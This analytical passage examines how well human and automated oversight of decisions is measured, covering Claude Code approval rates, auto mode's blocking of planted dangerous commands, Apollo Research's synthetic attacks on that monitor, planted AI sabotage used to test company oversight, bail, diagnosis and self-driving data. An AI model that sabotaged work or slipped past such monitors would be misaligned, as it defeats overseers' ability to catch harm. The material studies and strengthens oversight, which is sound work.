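Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly vigilant user who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was known and most people got it wrong.

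The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which counts against the idea that people simply defer to the machine. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and are about what the user wants done, so people have more reason to read them. But a user may reject a sound plan because it has given her a better idea, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans.

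Anthropic ran the test to compare people with an automated check called auto mode, which reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the human testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

Judging by those six, people would add very little as a second line of defense. Auto mode and the testers together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, even lower than their overall rate. Those commands were probably also harder for people to spot.

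There are reasons to be careful with this comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. A more serious problem is that the 13.6% and the 89% are both hit rates, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rates. A check that blocked every command would have had a hit rate of 100%. Anthropic was also arguing for its own new default, which lets its product work longer without stopping. Still, a difference of 75 percentage points is too large for most of these problems to explain.

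The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, they would have included more harmless ones, which alone would have lowered the auto mode percentage.

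An automated reviewer has to be tested with planted errors, just as a human one does. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and found that auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate fell to 7%. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which matters because a developer could otherwise fix only the particular errors in the test.

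The same problem limits what a benefits agency can learn from planted errors, because the agency can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. Before Michigan's agency understood how averaging wages over a quarter affected claimants, nobody there would have known to plant a case like the woman's in the invented example.

### How far the machine's answer moves the human one

Seeing the machine's recommendation may also change a reviewer's judgment, as it did for the crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Showing them GPT-4's labels removed roughly 70–80% of the disagreement, and a log of overrides would contain only the disagreement that remained.

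For answers on a scale, researchers measure this influence with the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a caseworker reads a file about a late report and decides on a penalty of four weeks without benefits. She then sees that the software recommends twelve weeks, and settles on ten. She has moved six of the eight weeks toward the software's recommendation, so her weight of advice is 0.75. The log still records an override because her penalty differs from the recommendation. An agency could therefore have a high override rate even though its caseworkers' decisions depend mostly on the software.

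A high weight of advice isn't necessarily bad. If the caseworker's errors and the software's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate mixture gives the software a weight of

caseworker's error variance / (caseworker's error variance + software's error variance)

If a caseworker and the software are equally accurate, she should move halfway toward the software's estimate. If her typical error is twice as large as the software's, she should move 80% of the way. A caseworker with a weight of 0.8 may therefore be using good advice sensibly.

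It matters more whether the weight a caseworker gives to advice changes with its quality. The agency could test this by planting some bad recommendations among the sound ones. A caseworker who moves 80% of the way toward sound advice but only 20% of the way toward bad advice is reviewing it, while one who moves 80% of the way toward both is not, even though her average looks reasonable.

The formula needs a first answer, which has to be a blind judgment. Collecting one for every case would double much of the work, and some people may stick to a first answer just because they have written it down. An agency could limit the extra work by hiding the recommendation at first on a random 5% of cases. Yes-or-no decisions have no distance to measure, but the agency can count how often a caseworker who first disagreed with the software switches to its answer.

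### When does human involvement count in law?

The quality of review has legal consequences in Europe. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection regulators have advised that an agency cannot avoid the article by having someone approve decisions without considering them. Human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

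In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to an earlier stage of the process, the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

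The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that departs from the score in one case in 1,000 probably does, but it might also have reached the same answers from its own files. The weight of advice fits the court's phrase better than the override rate does, because it measures how far the score changed the lender's mind. A lender that wanted to show its independence would do better to have staff judge a sample of applications without the score than to cite its override rate.

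The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act sets no minimum override rate, which is sensible because staff could meet one by overriding decisions at random, as Dan does.

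The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems must make it possible for overseers to understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that the article does not specify well how much understanding is enough. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output, and that the design help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A reviewer could have all of this and still miss 47 of 50 errors.

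Besides the evidence that people are poor at oversight, Green argues that requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected. When the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer who failed to stop it. Green would instead make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they plan. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it.

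One reply is that people fail less in some settings than in others. The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of plans. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Human review may work if reviewers have fewer cases and clearer responsibility.

Another reply is that a reviewer does more than detect errors. Someone wrongly accused of fraud needs a person who will listen to her and has the power to cancel the accusation. A reviewer who is bad at finding the one false flag in a pile can still be good at correcting it once the claimant calls.

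Neither reply defeats Green's main point that the agency should have to produce the evidence. If a redesigned review process works, the agency can show it by testing the process with planted errors. But the same evidence can support opposite policies. Green treats poor human review as a reason to hesitate before adopting the machine, while Anthropic treats it as a reason to have another machine do the reviewing. Who is right in a given case depends on how harmful the remaining errors are. A check that misses 11% of dangerous commands may be acceptable for a programmer with good backups, but much harder to accept in a system that cuts off people's income.

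### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

An AI agent such as Claude Code takes a long series of actions instead of making one recommendation per case. People can oversee it by approving each action, or by letting it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. The two methods produce different records, and either record can be misleading on its own.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they use automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. New users interrupt in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), and experienced users in around 9%.

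Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users checking each action beforehand and rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favorable, saying experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

We can't settle this from the interruption rate, because it leaves out the actions that people refuse to approve. Suppose, for illustration, that a new user gets ten permission prompts in a turn and has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. She will reject at least one in about 26% of turns, in addition to any interruptions. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off can intervene only by interrupting, and does so in 9% of turns. The experienced user interrupts more often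 than the new user but intervenes much less often overall.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, in 7% the user had already received enough help, and in 5% the user had changed their mind about what they wanted. A faster model would therefore get fewer interruptions even if its judgment were no better.

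A model that asks more questions would also be interrupted less. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If it asks a user which of two approaches she prefers, she doesn't need to interrupt it later for choosing the wrong one. This is a good way to work, but the interruption rate doesn't count the judgment people exercise when they answer the agent's questions.

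Other data can make a falling override rate easier to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Such an improvement would be surprising if the staff had merely stopped paying attention, so better software is a more plausible explanation for the fall in interventions. However, these figures don't show whether staff caught the errors that remained.

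Users also decide which actions produce a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The 97% approval rate excludes all the actions that these settings allowed without a prompt.

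This can push the rate in either direction. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts, of which 90 are routine, and rejects three of the other ten. Her approval rate is 97%. If she writes a rule to approve the routine commands automatically, she sees only the other ten prompts, and rejecting the same three gives her an approval rate of 70%. Her rejection rate has risen tenfold, so she appears stricter even though her decisions haven't changed.

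Approval rates from before and after August 14, 2026 will be especially hard to compare. On that date, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Claude Code's paid plans, so most actions in those sessions no longer go to a person for approval. Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts that people still see will therefore come disproportionately from sessions where something has already gone wrong, so a higher rejection rate would not mean that users had become more careful.

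### A person was involved, but what did the person do?

Companies also report how much of an agent's work involves a person. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface had a human in the loop. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, so people were least involved in the work that was hardest to check. However, Claude made these classifications from limited context, and some customers may review the work later in ways Anthropic cannot see.

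Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure is useful evidence of how far automation has gone but much weaker evidence of oversight, because someone who steers an agent by asking for a new feature may not have checked any of the code. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 73%, which is a share of individual actions, most of them much smaller than a code change.

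Better measures would record what review achieves. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. They are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. This differs from the gap between human and machine decisions, and it can grow while the override rate stays the same, for example if agents start doing more dangerous work.

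Their most direct measure is the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs, and record what kind of human review each had received, how serious any defects were, and whether anyone found them during review, before release or only afterward. If a low override rate were followed by few serious defects, that would suggest the machine was good, whereas many serious defects would suggest the review was not working.

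The company probably sends its most difficult changes for close review, which makes it hard to compare defect rates between levels of review. If 2% of closely reviewed changes turned out to have a serious defect, compared with 1% of changes that nobody reviewed, the gap could be due to the difficulty of the changes rather than the review. The company could find out by taking changes of the same kind and choosing at random which ones get the closer review. Chan and colleagues also point out that later checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors, in which case a defect rate could be low partly because the checks missed AI errors.

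Another of their metrics is how often a company's oversight catches planted misconduct. To measure this, the company tells an AI system to sabotage an experiment, insert a hidden weakness or manipulate an evaluation, all in an isolated copy of its working environment. The result shows whether the company could detect sabotage, but not how often its systems would attempt it without being told to.

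Two simpler metrics would help explain a low override rate. Software could track how long researchers spend reviewing AI output. If a team approves 600 changes a week and spends ten hours on review, each change gets an average of one minute, and a low override rate should not reassure anyone. Companies could also keep a list of the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including no approval. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell which actions the override rate leaves out.

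Chan and colleagues consider time tracking and permission lists among the easiest of their oversight metrics to start with, and studying defects the most laborious. Companies may well adopt only the easy ones. Time spent is a rough guide to how carefully someone reviewed a decision, since a reviewer can look at a screen for ten minutes without thinking, but a very short time can show that careful review was impossible.

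Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these figures shows whether anyone understands the code. An engineer may send an agent's work back five times because the program keeps crashing, and accept the sixth version because it runs. Her intervention rate is high, but she may not understand how the program works. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

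They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI assistance. As in a thesis defense, the team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves. They would not have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally knows. If the team failed, development of that work and any release that depended on it would stop until the team fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

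This has a threshold and a consequence, which most override statistics lack. It is also hard to pass by clicking approve without reading, and the prospect of an audit might make engineers read more carefully. But an engineer who understands a piece of work may still miss what is wrong with it. She could explain the design of a payment system fluently and still approve the one command in fifty that deletes the database, especially late in the day. The audit would need to be paired with planted errors to show whether she catches them.

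## Is a departure from human judgment an error?

Planted errors are a good test of a reviewer because someone already knows the right answer. In ordinary work nobody does, so when a caseworker and the software disagree about a claim, the log shows the disagreement but not which of them was wrong.

When a person and a machine disagree, sometimes the machine is right, sometimes the person is right, and sometimes no outcome can show who was right. A payroll record that arrives a month late can show whether a claimant was working in a given week. But whether caring for a sick relative is a good enough reason to quit a job depends on what the benefit is for, so no record can settle it.

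Suppose three offices each compare their caseworkers with the same software on 1,000 claims, and each finds 80 disagreements. They then investigate all 80:

| | Machine right | Caseworker right | No outcome can settle it | Errors if the software decides instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 60 | 10 | 10 | 50 fewer |
| East office | 10 | 60 | 10 | 50 more |
| West office | 10 | 10 | 60 | No change |

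The north, east and west offices all have a disagreement rate of 8%. But the north office has a good case for using the software, the east office has a good case for getting rid of it, and the west office mostly needs someone to decide what its policy is.

A machine's accuracy can differ from a person's by no more than the rate at which they disagree. If caseworkers are right on 95% of claims and the software disagrees with them on 2%, the software is right on 93% to 97%. If the caseworkers are right on only 40%, the same disagreement rate means the software is right on 38% to 42%. A small gap is therefore reassuring only when the human judgments are accurate, and a large gap could mean that the software is much better than the people, much worse, or about as accurate.

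*On Agreeing with AI*, the critique of the stroke-rehabilitation study, argues that evaluations which reward agreement favor the tools that add the least, because a machine that repeats what the therapist already sees is redundant. It recommends following patients over time instead, to see whether they regain their independence sooner and whether therapists miss fewer impairments. Those are the right goals for the tool. But the paper goes too far in claiming that agreement doesn't matter at all when a machine assists people. Outcomes can take months to arrive, and until then, close agreement with clinicians who have a good record is some evidence that the machine is safe to use.

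Another approach is to measure both sides against a shared standard instead of against each other. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose scoring any decision-maker, whether a person, a machine or the two working together, by the share of its decisions that meet a stated standard. Suppose the north office finds that both sides were right on 900 of the 920 claims where they agreed. If it leaves out the ten claims that no outcome can settle, the caseworkers score 92% and the software 97%. These scores are much more useful than the 8% disagreement rate, but the office can calculate them only if it knows the right answers.

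### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A judge deciding bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released before trial. That prediction can be checked only if the judge releases the defendant. Someone in jail can't miss a court date, so there is no record of whether he would have. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are missing for some cases because a past decision prevented them from being observed.

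Suppose a judge and a piece of software each decide on the same 100 defendants, and each would release 70:

| | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 60 | 6 |
| Judge releases, software jails | 10 | 5 |
| Judge jails, software releases | 10 | Unknown |
| Both jail | 20 | Unknown |

The judge released 70 people, and 11 of them (16%) missed court. The software would have released 60 of the same people, six of whom missed court, along with ten whom the judge jailed. The software's rate of missed appearances would be 9% if all ten had appeared and 23% if none had. It could be much better or much worse than the judge, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which.

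The ten might not have behaved like released defendants with similar files, since the judge may have jailed them because of something that isn't in the files. Perhaps one of them told the court that he was about to leave the state.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided much of this problem using data on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict from a defendant's charge, criminal record and age whether he would fail to appear in court. They then used the fact that some judges are much stricter than others despite seeing similar defendants.

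Suppose the judge in the example who released 70 defendants has a more lenient colleague who released 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 18 of the 90 missed court. The software then selects the 20 of those 90 that it rates riskiest to be jailed as well, which leaves 70 released, as under the strict judge. If 11 of those 20 had missed court, then seven of the remaining 70 did, or 10%, compared with the strict judge's 16%. Nobody has to guess how anyone would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 90.

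On the real data, the model was better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional people to jail. But the method depends on the judges seeing similar defendants. It also tests only the model's choice of whom to jail among people a lenient judge released, so it can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation. If the model had released as many people as the judges did but chosen them by predicted risk, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law told judges to consider. In the simulation, the model releases some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would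 have behaved from the behavior of similar people who were released. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that the model ranks defendants better, which the comparison of strict and lenient judges supports independently.

Comparisons between judges and software should hold the release rate fixed, to separate a judge's view of how many people to jail from her skill at predicting who will miss court. A judge who releases 85 defendants out of 100 will probably see more missed court dates than software that releases 70, even if she ranks the defendants by risk exactly as the software does. She may release more because she thinks jailing people before trial is a serious harm.

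### When the judge wants something else

The main objection to the bail study is that judges may have different aims from the one the model was built for. A judge may care more about a small risk of violence than a large risk of a missed court date, or may want to avoid widening racial disparities in jail. If so, she might look like a poor predictor because of those aims, and some of her apparent errors would not be errors.

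Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence against the view that judges were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence or more equality, because using the model could improve all three at once.

Outcomes can't resolve disagreements about aims that don't appear in the data. Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant because he is the only person looking after two small children. A model that uses only the charge and his record recommends jail, and correctly predicts that he will miss court. The judge may still think she made the right decision. Whether she did depends on whether the law allowed her to consider the children and, if so, how much they should count. The missed court date doesn't settle either question, so this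 disagreement belongs in the third group even though the outcome is known.

This argument is also easy to abuse, because a judge could defend any bad prediction by saying afterward that she had been pursuing some other aim. That would be harder if judges were asked to record their reasons when they depart from the model, before they know what the defendant does. An agency could then check whether the recorded reason was true and whether the law allowed it.

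### Diagnoses that doctors miss

Medicine offers a clearer example of a machine that is useful because it disagrees with people. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The company's announcement was Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026):

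| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

If a system diagnoses 83% of cases correctly and a doctor diagnoses 36% of them correctly, their diagnoses must differ on at least 47% of the cases. A hospital that required any diagnostic system to agree with this doctor on 90% of these cases would exclude every system that was right more than 46% of the time, but it would accept one that copied all of the doctor's diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

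We can say that the system was right because each of the complex cases came with a published diagnosis to compare both sides with. The stroke study had no such third source.

However, the cases were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same benchmark, describes how the complex cases worked. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing a result only when asked for it.

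If the published case doesn't mention a test, the language model makes up a plausible result. At first it replied "Not Available", but this hinted that the test was a dead end and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies and flagged eight as possibly problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

Another language model then grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or above counts as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same. Physicians also graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and agreed well with the automated grader (kappa was 0.70 and 0.87). In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the automated grader was too strict. The grading therefore seems sound enough, and a difference of 47 points is far too large for a few grading errors to explain.

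It is less clear what the result means for a hospital. A leading journal published the complex cases because they were hard to diagnose, and a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist. The study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not specialist teams. It also involved no patients, so it can't show whether a better diagnosis would have led to better treatment. Some of the diseases may have no good treatment, and some of the tests may carry risks.

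Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. It's good that the physicians will judge independently. But if the researchers make only that comparison, they will again be measuring agreement, possibly with the less accurate side. They would also need to follow the patients until it became clear what was wrong with them.

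### Values, accuracy and reach

A machine can also depart from a person's judgment because it has different goals, which might worry the medics in DARPA's program. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a person should delegate despite this depends on how far the machine's values differ from hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are open to it (its "reach"). People already make this trade-off when they hire a financial adviser who charges more than they would like but knows much more than they do.

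In one of their examples, Alice has a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She can open it and take whatever is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is 2, so if she decides for herself, she always opens it. Bob first looks in another box, which tells him an amount that is not in Alice's.

Suppose first that Bob wants exactly what Alice wants. If he sees the 8, he knows that her box contains −5 or 3, which average −1, so he leaves it shut. Otherwise he opens it. Alice gets an average of 2.33, so she should let him decide.

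In the version that Herrmann and colleagues analyze, Bob also has interests of his own. Half of the time he gets an extra 4 for opening the box, and half of the time opening it costs him 3. With the bonus he always opens it, and with the cost he opens it only if he has seen the −5. Alice's average falls to 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she would get by herself, so she should keep the decision. (The published scores make her advantage look larger because the sum leaves out two of the cases in which Bob rightly opens the box.)

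Both versions of Bob depart from Alice's choice one time in three, so a regulator who measured the gap would get 33% for each, although one makes Alice better off and the other makes her worse off. Even knowing exactly how Bob's values differ from Alice's wouldn't be enough to judge whether she should hire him. If his information were better, or his bonus smaller, she might do well to hire him despite his interests.

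Reach is the easiest of the three to overlook. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, and both can open any of three boxes. They always make the same choices, and average 0.67 per box. But Bob can also open two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so he averages 1.9 across all five. Alice should clearly delegate to him. Yet a comparison on the same cases would cover only the three boxes they share, and would show no gap.

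Giving software powers that human decision-makers lack can also make outcomes worse. Suppose a benefits agency tests its software on claims that caseworkers have already decided and finds that it agrees with them almost perfectly. The agency then lets the software freeze claimants' bank accounts, which no caseworker has the power to do. The disagreement rate on claims can't show how well the software will decide whose accounts to freeze.

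Delegating every decision is much harder to justify than delegating one kind. If a person and a machine share values, she should hand over every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" it. This means that, for any quantity, learning that the machine expects at least a certain amount would lead her to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that she would have to agree with the machine's preferences between any two actions once she learned what it believed and wanted. Hardly anyone could honestly claim to meet this condition with an AI system.

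For a narrow set of decisions, she needs much less. Suppose a far too cautious forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when it is certain not to rain. A woman who has no idea whether it will rain, and must accept or refuse a single bet on it, can never expect to do worse by letting him decide. She would still disagree with some of his decisions if she knew his forecast, since even when rain was certain he would refuse a bet worth taking only if the chance of rain was at least 90%. Similarly, an agency could reasonably let software decide claims from people with one employer while caseworkers decide the rest.

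These are reasons not to use an alignment score alone to decide what to delegate. A triage system might match a medic's priorities perfectly but be poor at predicting who will survive. The medic might do better with a system whose priorities differ slightly from hers but which assesses injuries much more accurately.

The framework is more useful for showing an agency what it needs to find out than for giving it an answer. To apply it, the agency would have to assign probabilities to the machine's values, accuracy and reach, which are what it is unsure about. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by delegating sometimes and observing the results, but they acknowledge that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. They also assume that both sides maximize expected utility, which neither caseworkers nor language models reliably do.

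### Decisions that someone has to answer for

The framework evaluates a delegation by its results. On another view, some decisions are legitimate partly because the person who made them is answerable for them, so replacing that person is a loss even if the results are good.

Tasioulas begins *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes whatever he thinks best and leaves without explaining anything. The other treats free people, listens to them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they consent. The speakers in the dialogue agree that the second doctor is far better. Many people would still think so if both cured the same number of patients.

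Several legal scholars whom Tasioulas discusses take the opposite view about judges. Eugene Volokh would in principle let AI replace a judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as often as human judges' do. He sums up this approach as "consider the output, not the method". Richard Susskind thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it. Cass Sunstein hopes that algorithms will reduce "noise", the unwanted variation when some judges are harsher than others, or when one judge is harsher after her football team loses.

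There are good reasons to think that a departure from human judgment is not always an error. A defendant gains nothing from a judge's tiredness or prejudice, and a machine that departs from a judge who rules inconsistently may be closer to the law than she is. For many people, the alternative to an automated decision is no decision at all. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

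Volokh's test is weaker than it looks because language models can defend a wrong verdict coherently, as they did in the PRIMEAPE benchmark. A panel that read only the judgments might well approve a machine whose decisions matched the law in familiar cases but relied on reasoning that would fail in unfamiliar ones.

The objection from legitimacy is different because it would apply even if all the machine's decisions were good. Tasioulas quotes Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, on the common perception of AI as "an infernal machine". People fear that it would not be democratically accountable, and that it could not relax a rule to avoid an injustice or respond to pleas for mercy. Tasioulas points out that philosophers dispute whether judges should relax rules or show mercy at all; Kant, for example, was hostile to both.

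Accountability is the strongest of these concerns. Suppose a state gives its governor the power to pardon prisoners, and she hands the job to software that picks more deserving prisoners than she would have. The voters gave this power to someone they could question and remove from office, but if they object to a pardon, the governor can only say that the software chose it. She could regain much of the lost legitimacy by reading the software's recommendations, deciding for herself and defending her decisions in public. As the evidence on human review suggests, signing whatever the software recommended would not be enough, because she would be accountable in name only.

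Mercy can also make it hard to tell whether a departure is an error. In Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal, the judges often departed from precedent to spare a remorseful defendant and GPT-4o never did, but no later event could show which decisions were right. Whether to count the judges' leniency as noise or the model's decisions as a failure depends on whether one thinks appeal judges should follow precedent or temper the law with sympathy.

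The argument from legitimacy is strongest where the law gives someone discretion and expects them to answer for how they use it, as with sentencing and pardons. It is much weaker for arithmetic, such as multiplying a weekly benefit by seven, which doesn't require an elected official. A diagnosis is also right or wrong no matter who makes it, although the choice of treatment depends partly on what the patient is willing to go through.

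A small gap doesn't meet the objection either. Software that correctly predicted every pardon the governor would have granted would have a disagreement rate of zero. But if it issued the pardons by itself, she still wouldn't have made the decisions. For powers like this, the public needs to know who considered each case and who will answer for the result, and a comparison of decisions can't show that.

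## How do safety engineers measure the gap?

Engineers who automate driving and flying can check their measures of the gap against physical events such as collisions. Pardons don't allow this kind of check, because no later event can prove a pardon wrong. Some popular measures in driving and flying have done badly when checked.

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving car is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain the usual calculation. If a test ends without a death, an evaluator can claim 95% confidence that the death rate is below some limit, provided that cars at that limit would have had at most a 5% chance of the same result. The number of miles needed is about 3 divided by the limit in deaths per mile. Showing that cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles therefore takes about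 300 million miles without a death. Companies drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, so at that pace the test would take about 33 years.

Human safety drivers take over from test cars far more often than the cars crash. This makes takeovers a tempting substitute.

### Disengagements in California

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to count their disengagements. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement occurred when the automated mode switched off because of a detected failure, or when safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". In cars without a driver, it occurred when safety required deactivating the technology. Each year, companies reported the circumstances of each disengagement and the miles driven to the state's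 Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these figures for three of the companies in the 2025 reports:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used these figures to argue that Nuro's cars were not ready for the robotaxi service Nuro was planning with Uber. By the same reasoning, Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's. Chance doesn't explain that difference, since even with only 20 events Zoox's true figure is probably above 39,000 miles, but the comparison doesn't show whose cars drive better.

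One reason is that companies test in different places. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles on city streets. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways and the rest on city streets will report about 8,500 miles per disengagement, while one that drives only 10% on freeways will report about 1,100 for the same car. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that companies also choose different vehicles and testing strategies, so the rate reflects test conditions as well as the system.

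The reports also left out most of Waymo's driving, because companies had to report disengagements only in testing, not in commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If Waymo used its test permits mainly for new areas and new software, the reported miles would have been among its hardest.

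Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over, so identical cars can have very different disengagement rates. Suppose a car would hit something once in 100,000 miles if nobody intervened. Over that distance, a nervous driver takes over 50 times and a relaxed one takes over twice, and both prevent the crash. The nervous driver's car averages 2,000 miles per disengagement and the relaxed driver's averages 50,000. A third driver who never takes over would record no disengagements, but the car would crash.

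For similar reasons, an improving disengagement rate is weak evidence of safety. The software may be getting better, or the drivers may be getting used to it. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of the rate useful for planning a test program, but argue against basing safety claims on them.

Finally, someone has to decide when safety "requires" a takeover. The Robot Report notes that California left each company to determine what counted as a disengagement. Even the DMV has described the rule inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the rule's text. A company that reported disengagements by the DMV's description would have looked far worse than one that followed the regulation.

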